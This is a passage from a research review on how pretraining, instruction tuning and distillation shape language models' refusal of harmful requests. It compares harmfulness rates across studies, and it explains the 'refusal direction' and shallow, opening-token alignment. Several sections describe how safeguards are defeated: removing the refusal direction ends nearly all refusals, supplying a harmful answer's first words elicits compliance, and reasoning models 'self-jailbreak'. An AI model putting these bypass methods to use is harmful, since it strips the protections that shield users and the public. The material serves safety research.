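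The system prompt may also account for much of the result. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers' later reasoning version passed 54% of tests on malicious requests without a system prompt and 93% with one adapted from the earlier assistant's. The 92% is therefore probably a better measure of the assistant with its system prompt than of the effect of its training data.

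### Reasoning models trained on worked solutions

The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted to make several small models better at solving problems, so it used distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The training text included many worked solutions and was written by R1, DeepSeek's large reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The small models turned out to refuse very few requests.

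*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them before adding any safety training of its own. The models gave harmful answers to between 52% and 67% of HarmBench requests, and to between 54% and 82% of requests in StrongREJECT, another collection of direct requests. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) found that the distilled model based on Llama 3.1 8B refused 45% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 98% for Meta's own chat version. The 55% that the distilled model did not refuse is close to the 54% harmful answers that *THINKSAFE* found for the same model, even though the two studies used different judges.

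The distilled model in Halloran's Llama comparison never had Meta's safety training, because DeepSeek started from the Llama 3.1 base model. The comparison therefore does not show a safe model becoming unsafe. A second pair in the study may show a real loss, since the comparison model refused 81% of requests and the distilled one refused 39%. Halloran lists the comparison model as Qwen2.5-14B, which is the name of the base model DeepSeek started from. If the name is accurate, training on R1's output halved the refusal rate.

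Such training can also make a model less safe after its developer has taught it to refuse. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training on harmless reasoning tasks led such models to comply with harmful requests, even when nobody tried to trick them. The paper attributes this to the models becoming more compliant in general and using their reasoning to make a request seem less harmful than it was.

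A simple formula helps to show how the two could work together. If $x$ is the request and $r$ is the working that the model writes first, the chance of a harmful answer is

$$p(\text{comply} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{comply} \mid x, r)$$

The first factor is the chance that the model writes a particular piece of reasoning, and the second is the chance that it complies after writing it. In a set of worked solutions, nearly every problem is followed by a full attempt at solving it. Training on that set makes the model more likely to treat any request as a problem to solve, which shifts the first factor towards reasoning that looks for a method. Greater general compliance raises the second factor. The answer also depends on the reasoning before it, so if the model has written that the user probably has a good reason for asking, it then answers the question as if it were harmless.

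Writing out reasoning before answering may add some risk even without further training. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compared ordinary and thinking modes on AdvBench with no attack. The share of safe answers fell much more in thinking mode for Pangu-Embedded-7B (from 99.8% to 75.0%) than for Qwen3 8B (from 99.0% to 97.3%).

Compliant reasoning models can still recognise many harmful requests. Lee and colleagues told each model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, and trained the model on those responses with the hint removed. The distilled 8-billion-parameter model's HarmBench rate fell from 52% to 27%. They warn that the method assumes the model has some knowledge from earlier safety training, which a plain base model may lack.

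### The rates side by side

The table gives the share of harmful answers without a safety system prompt. "Later training" means the training after pretraining.

| Model | Later training | Test | Judge | Harmful answers | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 20,000 Alpaca pairs | 50 malicious instructions | People | 88% | Bianchi and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 20,000 Alpaca pairs | SALAD-Bench with attack techniques | Automatic judge | about 58% | Pham and colleagues |
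| Dolly v2 12B | Instructions written by Databricks staff | SimpleSafetyTests | People | 69% | Vidgen and colleagues |
| Open Assistant 12B | Examples written by volunteers | SimpleSafetyTests | People | 60% | Vidgen and colleagues |
| Wizard-Mega 13B | ShareGPT and other data, refusals filtered out | SimpleSafetyTests | People | 50% | Vidgen and colleagues |
| Vicuna 13B | ShareGPT | SimpleSafetyTests | People | 24% | Vidgen and colleagues |
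| Llama 2 13B | Several rounds of safety tuning | SimpleSafetyTests | People | 0% | Vidgen and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, chat version | Undisclosed | AdvBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | Kim and Kim |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, base version | 1,024 Alpaca pairs and 256 safety examples | AdvBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | Kim and Kim |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | Undisclosed | AdvBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | Kim and Kim |
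| R1-Distill 1.5B | Text written by R1 | HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 | 67% | Lee and colleagues |
| R1-Distill 7B | Text written by R1 | HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 | 57% | Lee and colleagues |
| R1-Distill 8B | Text written by R1 | HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 | 52% | Lee and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba's chat and reasoning training | HarmBench | Llama Guard 3 | 35% | Lee and colleagues |

Within each of three studies (Vidgen and colleagues, Kim and Kim, and Lee and colleagues), the rows share a test and a judge, so readers can compare them. Comparisons across studies are much weaker. For example, the two Alpaca rows involve similar training data but different base models, tests and judges, so the lower figure on SALAD-Bench does not mean that attack techniques made a model safer. Even within a study, most of the models differ in base model and size as well as in data. The two Mistral rows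 come closest to isolating the effect of later training.

The original 88% is the highest rate in the table. General instruction tuning can produce a rate that high, but 88% is a poor estimate of the typical rate.

### Why one model can have several rates

The rate of unsafe answers varies widely with the subject of the request. Wizard-Mega gave unsafe answers to 5 of the 20 requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, but to 15 of 20 about physical harm and 15 of 20 about scams. Wording may also affect the rate. Across all models and both system prompt settings, Vidgen and colleagues found that 23% of answers to instructions were unsafe, compared with 18% of answers to questions. They did not write the same requests in both forms, so the difference could come from the subjects rather than the wording.

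The choice of test matters most for models that already refuse clear cases. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3 0.6B gave harmful answers to 68% of HarmBench prompts and 66% of StrongREJECT prompts. With the same judge, Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers to 35% and 4%. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, which a model that has learned to refuse requests for weapons may not treat as harmful.

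Rates for Llama 3.1 8B's chat version vary just as widely. It complied with 7% of AdvBench requests in Kim and Kim's study but failed 37% of the malicious requests in the report on the reasoning version of Foundation-Sec. Results can differ even on the same test. Qwen2.5 7B's chat version complied with 13% of AdvBench requests in Kim and Kim's study, while 5% of its answers were unsafe in the comparison of thinking modes.

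Part of such a difference can come from the prompt template, the fixed text and markers that surround a user's message. Chat models learn to answer when they see the markers used in their training. To treat all models alike, Vidgen and colleagues put the plain label "USER" before every request. Vicuna often continued the request instead of answering it, which surprised them in a chat model. They counted continuations that only repeated the request as not unsafe, but often counted those that added graphic detail as unsafe. A tuned model given an unfamiliar template may behave partly like a base model, which makes its rate a poorer measure of its tuning.

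A model must also be able to write a usable answer before it can write a harmful one, so counting every non-refusal as harmful can overstate the rate. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search that repeatedly rewrote requests to get past the refusals of Google's Gemma models. The first Gemma model failed to refuse 59% of the time, but only 21% of its answers were both non-refusing and harmful. An earlier version of the paper had reported the 59% as the attack success rate. On 400 HarmBench requests that had not been rewritten, the same model's harmfulness rate was 5%.

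Less capable models do not always have low rates of unsafe answers. Flan-T5, with 3 billion weights, scored 37% on SimpleSafetyTests, where annotators counted a few useless answers as not unsafe. But the smallest Qwen3 model had the highest HarmBench rate in its family. It may have learned less about refusing than the larger ones, and Llama Guard can flag an answer as unsafe even if the instructions in it would not work.

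Base models can differ in how harmful they are before any instruction tuning. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of direct harmful requests, compared with 47.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.5% for Ministral 3 8B. Developers can influence this through the pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports a harmfulness rate of 44% for a standard base model and 11% for one pretrained with safety in mind. Tuning two models on the same 20,000 general instructions could therefore produce quite different baselines, depending on what each model learned in pretraining.

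## Refusals that base models already give

Pretraining alone can teach a model to decline harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Base LLMs refuse too*, 2024) gave three base models 100 harmful instructions, and the models refused 48% of them on average. The same models refused only 3% of harmless instructions. Their chat versions, which were trained further for conversation, refused 90% of the harmful instructions and 3% of the harmless ones.

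A model that wrote apologies at random would refuse harmful and harmless instructions equally often. The 45-point gap between the two refusal rates means that the base models already distinguished the two kinds of instruction, so later training did not have to create that ability from nothing. Researchers had commonly assumed that refusal develops only during fine-tuning.

The three models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion weights, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and Meta's first LLaMA with 7 billion, which Bianchi and colleagues had tuned on Alpaca. The harmful instructions came from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The team generated each answer by always taking the most probable next token. They counted refusals by searching for phrases and expected to miss some, because the wording of refusals is less predictable in base models than in chat models.

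Not all of the other 52% of answers were harmful, since LLaMA sometimes just repeated the instruction.

A base model also needs some sign that an answer should come next, so Kissane and colleagues labelled the two speakers as user and assistant. The template from Qwen's chat version worked well for the Qwen base model. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until they changed its template slightly. For LLaMA, they left out the usual system prompt of Vicuna, its chat version, because that prompt describes a helpful and polite assistant, which could have caused refusals by itself. Small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a base model's answers, so they advise against reading much into the exact refusal rates.

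Later measurements vary widely. The three newer base models tested in July 2026 for *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* refused 29.5% to 97.5% of direct requests, while their chat versions refused 85.5% to 100%. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates of 15% to 48% for the base models it tested, and *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found little refusal in a base model from the open OLMo family.

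The same base model can refuse at different rates in different tests. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), the Llama 3.1 8B base model refused 21% of 100 AdvBench requests, compared with 47.5% of the requests in the July 2026 test. The requests differed, and the prompts and scoring probably did too, so how unsafe a base model looks depends partly on how researchers ask.

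### The refusal direction

Kissane and colleagues tested whether a base model and its chat version refuse for the same internal reasons, which refusal rates don't show. They used a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In LLaMA 7B the list has 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The refusal direction is the line from the average point for harmless instructions to the average point for harmful ones. If $H$ is a set of harmful instructions, $S$ a set of harmless ones and $h(x)$ the activations for instruction $x$ at a chosen layer and token, then

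$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

where $\hat r$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. Arditi and colleagues used 128 instructions of each kind, and Kissane and colleagues used 32. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to single instructions, such as their topic, and leaves what the harmful ones have in common.

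To remove the direction from a model, researchers replace the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

The product $h \cdot \hat r$ measures how far the activations extend along the direction, and the formula subtracts that much. If $h$ were $(3, 4)$ and $\hat r$ were $(1, 0)$, the result would be $(0, 4)$, with the part along the direction removed and the rest unchanged. Researchers do this at every layer and every token so that later layers can't restore the removed part. To add the direction, they use $h' = h + \alpha r$ at the layer where they found it, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

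This definition of the direction uses only a difference between two sets of instructions and doesn't refer to refusal. A model could represent that difference without acting on it, so only the effects of adding and removing the direction can show that it is related to refusal.

Adding the refusal direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful instructions, whether the direction came from the base model or from its chat version. Adding it could also make the base models refuse harmless instructions. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in the Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 base models. Kissane and colleagues conclude that, in these two models, chat training strengthened a mechanism already learned in pretraining.

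In the LLaMA base model, removing the direction did not stop the refusals. This is stronger evidence about how the model refuses than the fact that adding the direction caused refusals. Adding a large amount of the direction might cause refusals through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, whereas removing it tests whether the model's own refusals depend on it. LLaMA's refusals apparently didn't depend on it, or they depended on more than one direction.

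Du and colleagues ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the base model with Meta's chat model and another tuned version, which other researchers had trained on the Tulu 3 data. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | No change | Own direction removed | Base model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21% | 17% | 17% |
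| Tuned on Tulu 3 data | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Meta's chat model | 98% | 1% | 95% |

Removing the base model's refusal direction hardly changed how often any of the three models refused. Even the base model's drop from 21% to 17% could be chance. But removing the Meta chat model's own direction ended almost all of its refusals, so tuning had made refusal depend on a direction that barely resembled the base model's.

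Du and colleagues found the same limit in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, two of the models in the earlier study. A direction from the chat model works in the base model, but a direction from the base model has little effect on the chat model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also found only a weak precursor of the tuned direction in the OLMo 3 base model. The cosine between the two directions was 0.155, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Tuning can therefore do more than strengthen a mechanism already in the base model. It can change how the model represents refusal, as well as how often it refuses.

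### Where the refusals come from

A model trained only to predict text might refuse requests for three reasons: its web data contains refusals by chatbots, its developers made deliberate choices about the pretraining data, or it learned from ordinary writing in which people decline requests. More than one of these explanations can be true, and two older models help distinguish between them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and people soon posted its answers across the web. Any model pretrained on text collected after that was probably trained on some chatbot refusals. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came later, and many of their refusals closely resembled those of chat models.

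Such text appears in open training data. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) collected 1,186 documents from the data of Olmo 3 7B with a paragraph that began "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". A person would be unlikely to write the last phrase, at least. Starting the model's answer with "I'm sorry" made it refuse more and made its activations more similar to those for these documents. The researchers note that they measured similarity, not cause. An answer that starts with an apology would probably resemble other text containing apologies, wherever the model had learned to refuse.

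LLaMA is the best test of whether base models learn to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals in their training data, because all its web data dates from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The remaining sources, such as books and computer code, made up less than a tenth of the mixture and are unlikely to contain ChatGPT's refusals. LLaMA still refused about half of the harmful instructions. General reluctance to answer doesn't explain this, because the three base models refused an average of 3% of harmless instructions, so LLaMA refused at most about 10% of them. Kissane and colleagues also cite other researchers' earlier finding that the Llama 2 7B base model, with data up to September 2022, refuses too.

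Chatbot text may still explain how newer models refuse. LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, which learned from ChatGPT conversations, gave long moral explanations. When the team added LLaMA's own refusal direction, the model often said it did not understand the request or could not help, which the team calls an "incompetent refusal". Chatbot text might also explain why removing a single direction worked in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 but not in LLaMA. But LLaMA is older and often less coherent than Gemma 2, and its pretraining differed in other ways, so the date of its data is only one possible cause.

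Readers of the post raised the second explanation in the comments. One reader, Lawrence Chan, pointed out that recent pretraining data often contains synthetic text or has been filtered for safety, and the team added this to their list of limitations. For Qwen 2, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text and mixed in examples of instructions. It may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5, though nobody outside the company can check. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. Filtering could produce refusals indirectly, because removing passages in which someone answers a dangerous question increases the share of passages in which someone declines. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* suggests filtering or deliberate safety examples as possible reasons for the high refusal rates in newer base models.

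LLaMA also counts against this explanation, because nothing known about its training data suggests that it contains synthetic refusals. One commenter who had favoured filtering withdrew the argument for that reason. Pythia 12B, a research model from the non-profit EleutherAI, allows a further check because its training data, the Pile, is public and dates from 2020. It refused 13% of harmful requests in a follow-up test by Kissane and colleagues. A reader who looked for a source found no examples of that kind of refusal in the Pile, and nothing in the filtering that would have added them.

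The remaining possible source of these refusals is ordinary human text. People turn down requests in novels, interviews and emails, and they do so more often when the request is criminal. Online forums also contain many replies from people who say they can't help because they don't know how, which would fit the incompetent refusals. The labels in the prompt may matter as well. One commenter noted that a "henchman" would probably have fewer scruples than an "assistant". A model continuing the words of an assistant will draw on text about assistants, who are usually law-abiding.

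Pythia seems to support this idea, because it refused every harmful request once the team added Vicuna's system prompt about a polite assistant. However, many of these were incompetent refusals, and the team gave no refusal rate for harmless requests, so Pythia may have been declining almost everything. The same doubt applies to the 13%, especially as the model often wrote nonsense.

LLaMA therefore provides most of the evidence that human text is enough to produce a substantial refusal rate. The newer models probably owe their chatbot-like wording, and perhaps some of their higher rates, to text that chatbots wrote. A proper test would pretrain the same model twice, once with the suspected refusals in the data and once without them. Wang and colleagues did something like this for mathematical reasoning, replacing the word "okay" with "chicken" throughout a training mixture of 10 billion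 tokens. When the retrained model had to begin its answers with "Chicken", it solved 37% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited text. Editing the documents that contain apologies in a similar way could show how much of a base model's refusing comes from them.

### Putting safety into pretraining

Researchers have also added refusals to pretraining data on purpose. This shows how far pretraining can change a base model's behaviour, but not where LLaMA's refusals came from.

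*Safety Pretraining* used models with 1.7 billion weights. The team first scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using classifiers built with the help of GPT-4 labels. A language model then rewrote moderately harmful text so that it explained the harm. For instance, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The team used the most harmful text to create dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. They also turned these dialogues into educational articles about why such requests are wrong. Finally, they scattered a warning tag through text that remained unsafe, so that the finished model could avoid continuations likely to contain the tag.

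Together, these measures cut the base model's harmfulness rate from 44% to 11%, as mentioned earlier. Because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, the team tested it by turning harmful requests into unfinished texts and checking how it completed them. The dialogues with refusals are safety examples introduced during pretraining. A developer who fine-tunes such a base model only on general instructions would therefore still be using safety data, perhaps without knowing it.

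The team also tested which measures mattered. They pretrained models on different selections of data, safety-tuned each one, and then trained it further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before measuring harmfulness. A model pretrained on the unfiltered data gave harmful answers 38.8% of the time. Keeping only text with a safety score of 0 raised this to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten text lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the educational articles lowered it to 20.0%.

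Filtering alone therefore made matters worse. The team attributes this to the model never having seen unsafe material and so not learning how to respond to it. The rise of five points is small compared with the later falls, and it comes from models that had already been through two further rounds of training, so it is better evidence of how well safety tuning lasts than of how a filtered base model behaves. The result makes filtering a less obvious explanation for why Gemma 2 refused more as a base model, but doesn't rule it out.

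Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, give another reason why filtering may fall short. They invented a small world of drugs and their effects, and trained models with 135 million weights on text about it. A narrow filter kept statements that a particular drug causes heart failure, because a patient might need to know about side effects, and removed only statements in the reverse direction, which name a drug that someone could use to cause heart failure. The models learned to refuse direct requests for such a drug, but under attack they gave correct answers about 31% of the time, having inferred them from the harmless statements. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on legitimate questions was 54%, compared with 73% under the narrow filter.

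Li and colleagues therefore left the pretraining text in place and added safety labels to it. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits each document into pieces of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each piece as safe or unsafe, and the method inserts the label directly after the piece. After an unsafe label, it also inserts the token that normally marks the end of a text, although the rest of the document still follows. A model trained to predict this text also learns to label what it has just written, and to stop after an unsafe label.

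The models had 1.7 billion weights, were pretrained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, and were tested before any tuning. The standard base model gave harmful completions 9.89% of the time. With the safety labels, the rate fell to 2.92%, and a version that also included short hints linking each piece to the next reached 1.01%. Part of this fall may occur simply because a model that stops after an unsafe label has less opportunity to write something harmful. Stopping there is useful, but it differs from declining a request at the outset.

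The standard models in the two projects also differed greatly, at 44% and 9.89%. Both had 1.7 billion weights and the same basic design, and Li and colleagues used completion prompts that the earlier project had published. But Li and colleagues' standard model was pretrained on different data and far less of it, and that data had already been filtered for quality and safety. The comparison within each project is therefore much more informative than a comparison between them.

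A safer base model does not necessarily become a safer assistant. Li and colleagues tuned their models on part of the Tulu 3 data, which includes safety examples. Afterwards, the standard model and the one trained with safety labels throughout both complied with almost no direct harmful requests. When an attacker supplied the first words of a harmful answer, a model that had seen the labels only in pretraining complied 65% of the time, about the same as the 64% for a model that had never seen them. Using the labels in both pretraining and tuning cut this to 7%.

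### LLaMA before and after Alpaca

The same concern applies to ordinary instruction tuning. The LLaMA base model refused about half of the harmful instructions in Kissane and colleagues' test, but after Bianchi and colleagues tuned it on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, it gave unsafe answers to 44 out of 50 in theirs. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the tuning removed most of the refusals that pretraining had produced.

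Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. Even at the edges of the 95% intervals, the base model would refuse about 40% of such instructions, and the tuned model would answer only about a quarter of them safely.

The two tests differed in nearly every other respect. Kissane and colleagues used JailbreakBench, while Bianchi and colleagues used their own malicious instructions. The base model's prompt added only user and assistant labels to the request, while the tuned model's prompt used Alpaca's template, which includes an instruction to complete the request. A phrase search counted the base model's refusals, while people judged whether the tuned model's answers were unsafe. Some of the base model's refusals may also have been claims that it was unable to do the task. Tuning would easily remove those, because training on thousands of completed tasks teaches a model that it can do what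 it is asked.

A clean comparison would test one base model before and after tuning on general instruction data with every refusal removed, using the same requests, template and judge. No published study appears to have done this. Du and colleagues come closest, because they used the same requests and the same phrase search for all versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals rose from 21% to 99% after tuning on the Tulu 3 data, but that data contains safety examples, so the result doesn't show what the general instructions would have done by themselves.

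Alpaca tuning still probably weakened LLaMA's refusals, because nearly all the Alpaca pairs show completed tasks. Vicuna started from the same LLaMA base model but learned from ChatGPT conversations that included refusals. The three chat models in Kissane and colleagues' study refused 90% of harmful instructions on average, so Vicuna must have refused at least about 70%, even if the other two refused everything. The same base model, which refused about half of harmful requests, thus became much more compliant after Alpaca tuning and more cautious after Vicuna tuning. The contents of the tuning data seem to have mattered more than the base model's initial refusal rate.

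## How the first words of an answer decide whether it is harmful

A base model that seldom refuses will usually write a safe answer if someone supplies the first few words of a refusal. This helps explain why a few hundred safety examples can change a model so much. The model mainly has to learn to open with a refusal, because it already learned during pretraining how such an answer continues.

The main evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The team gave two base models the 330 HEx-PHI requests, which came from a 2023 study also led by Xiangyu Qi, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and Gemma 7B 85.4%. The team then started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model write the rest. The rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, without any change to the models'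 weights. The chat versions, which Meta and Google had trained for safety, gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time without the added opening.

Some openings reduced harmfulness more than others. The harmfulness rate with "I am unable" was 8.1% for Llama 2 and 3.9% for Gemma, compared with about 14% for both with "I apologize". A model can apologize and still answer the request, for example by apologizing that its answer is short, whereas a sentence that begins with "I cannot" nearly always declines something.

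Safety-tuned models tend to open with a refusal. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The low rates show that the opening steers base models away from harmful text. The models may still not write the good refusals a developer wants from an assistant, since rambling or repetitive text also counts as harmless.

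### Where tuned models differ from base models

If safety tuning works mostly through the opening, a tuned model should differ from its base model mainly at the start of an answer. Researchers check this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the tuned model gives each possible next token $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and the base model gives it $Q(v)$, then

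$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. Suppose we sort tokens into those that begin a refusal and those that don't. If the tuned model gives the refusal group a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.12, the divergence is $0.95 \log(0.95/0.12) + 0.05 \log(0.05/0.88)$, or about 1.8.

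Qi and colleagues paired the HEx-PHI requests with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training had been undone. At each token of these answers, they compared how the tuned and base models would have continued. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the two differed much more at the first few tokens than later on. After several words of a harmful answer, the tuned model continued it much as the base model would have.

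In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at the first tokens and about 0.5 at later ones.

One explanation is that the training data never includes examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write safety examples naturally put the refusal first, rather than starting a guide to burglary and then declining to finish it. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is trained on scores of how good they are. As Qi and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

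Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a second explanation, which concerns the refusals themselves. A model computes a score $z_v$ for every token and turns the scores into probabilities. For a training token to which the model currently gives probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to that token's score is

$$\frac{\partial (-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

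A token with a probability of 0.01 gets an upward push of 0.99, while one with a probability of 0.98 gets a push of only 0.02. If the base model already assigns high probability to the rest of a refusal after "I cannot", the later tokens get only small pushes, and training changes the opening most. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where the base model is nearly certain of each later token.

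Real base models are less certain of later tokens than the proof assumes. On 256 harmful requests with matching refusals, the probability that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to about 0.5. The training update from an average later token is then about half its maximum size. A long refusal has many such tokens, and together they could affect training more than the opening does. Much of that training probably changes how refusals are worded, which has little effect on whether the model refuses. The proof is best taken as a reason to expect the pattern, and the gap in the training data as the simpler explanation.

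Bach and colleagues argue instead that the training signal weakens further into an answer, whatever the text contains. If that were the main cause, other kinds of safety training should have the same limit. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that safety training through written reasoning produced a high divergence throughout the answer, so the limit seems to depend on what developers train a model to write.

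### How large a change the opening needs

A small calculation shows how much the opening could account for. Let $p$ be the chance that a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal, $h_r$ the harmfulness rate after such an opening, and $h_o$ the rate after any other opening. The overall rate is

$$H = p\,h_r + (1-p)\,h_o$$

We can use 2.1% for $h_r$, the figure for Llama 2 with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate after other openings, $h_o$, is less certain. It was probably between the base model's average of 68.6%, which includes any refusals the model wrote unprompted, and the maximum of 100%. If training raises $p$ to 0.95, then $H$ is between $0.95 \times 0.021 + 0.05 \times 0.686$, or 5.4%, and $0.95 \times 0.021 + 0.05 \times 1$, or 7.0%. So a model could go from answering harmfully most of the time to about one time in sixteen without learning anything new about how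 to continue after an opening.

The change in $p$ is easiest to express in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because adding a constant to the scores of all refusing first tokens raises the log-odds of a refusal by that constant. The table shows the increase in log-odds needed to raise $p$ to 0.95 from three starting values.

| Starting chance of a refusal opening | Increase in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
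|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 3.0 | about 21 |
| 0.12 | 4.9 | about 140 |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | about 1,900 |

The value 0.48 is the average refusal rate of the three base models that refused some requests without tuning. 0.12 matches the share of safe answers from LLaMA after Alpaca training, and 0.01 represents a model that almost never refuses. In log-odds, even that model needs only about two and a half times the increase that a base model that often refuses needs.

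The increase must also apply only to harmful requests. The same three base models refused about 3% of harmless instructions, and adding 4.9 to the log-odds of refusal for every request would raise that to about 81%. A model therefore has to learn when to open with a refusal as well as how. A few hundred examples can teach it this only if it can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

This calculation is an illustration, not a fitted model. It combines figures from different models and tests, and it assumes that a refusal the model chooses works as well as one researchers supply. It also treats $h_r$ as fixed, though further training can change it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined a Qwen coding model tuned on harmful data. Among ten requests for which the model's initial chance of refusing was between 0.3 and 0.6, nine answers began with a refusal and then gave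 harmful content. In that model, an opening refusal no longer predicted much about the rest of the answer.

### Openings that do not apologise

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests from examples that don't open with a stock refusal phrase. Kim and Kim, whose 256 safety examples made a Mistral base model refuse nearly all direct harmful requests, also trained models on rearranged versions of those examples. They moved the refusal sentence to the middle or end of the response, removed it and left only the reasons, or removed the reasons. After training on any of these versions, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B complied with 0% to 6% of the requests in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

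The versions with reasons but no refusal sentence are the most informative. When asked how to blow up a house, a Llama model trained on these versions began by saying that this is highly illegal and dangerous, then suggested professional help. That opening makes step-by-step instructions unlikely to follow, much as "I cannot" does. Whether an answer is harmful seems to depend on whether its first words start to comply with the request.

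Training on refusal sentences without reasons worked a little less well on harder tests. On HarmBench, Mistral complied with 32% of requests after training on refusal sentences alone, compared with 20% after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on both. Reasons may help the model refuse requests that are less like those in its training data.

Some developers have moved away from fixed refusals. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but it rewarded GPT-5 Thinking for answers whose content was safe, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025).

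In reasoning models, the words that decide whether an answer is harmful come at the start of the reasoning. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek's small distilled models, which were trained on worked solutions and refuse few requests. Nearly all their responses to harmful requests began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. The researchers compared each model's activations with those of a related chat model along directions linked to refusal. The activations were fairly close while the models processed the request, then separated sharply at the first token of the response.

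Forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", reduced harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. A full sentence about thinking of safety first did slightly worse, leaving 24.6% and 10.5% of answers harmful.

Next, Yang and colleagues replaced the word with an artificial token, which they trained on 1,000 examples while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the token consists of 4,096 numbers, compared with the 2.1 million that Bianchi and colleagues adjusted in LLaMA. The token cut the harmfulness rates to 4.8% for the smaller model and 2.2% for the larger one. A token trained in the same way but placed before the user's request gave no protection, with rates of 64.9% and 41.9%. This difference is strong evidence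 that a small change has the most effect at the start of the response. The token was much less effective against disguised requests, and the larger model still gave harmful answers to 23% of those in a test called WildJailbreak.

*SAFEPATH* (2025) trained reasoning models to begin with an eight-token statement about safety. This reduced harmful outputs by up to 90% in the 8-billion-parameter distilled model.

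### Learning to refuse from responses alone

A safety example teaches a model two things at once: what a refusal looks like, and which request it belongs to. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, separated these by removing the requests. In their method, response tuning, the training text contains only a marker that opens the assistant's turn and then the response. The loss is the one used in instruction tuning, without the instruction:

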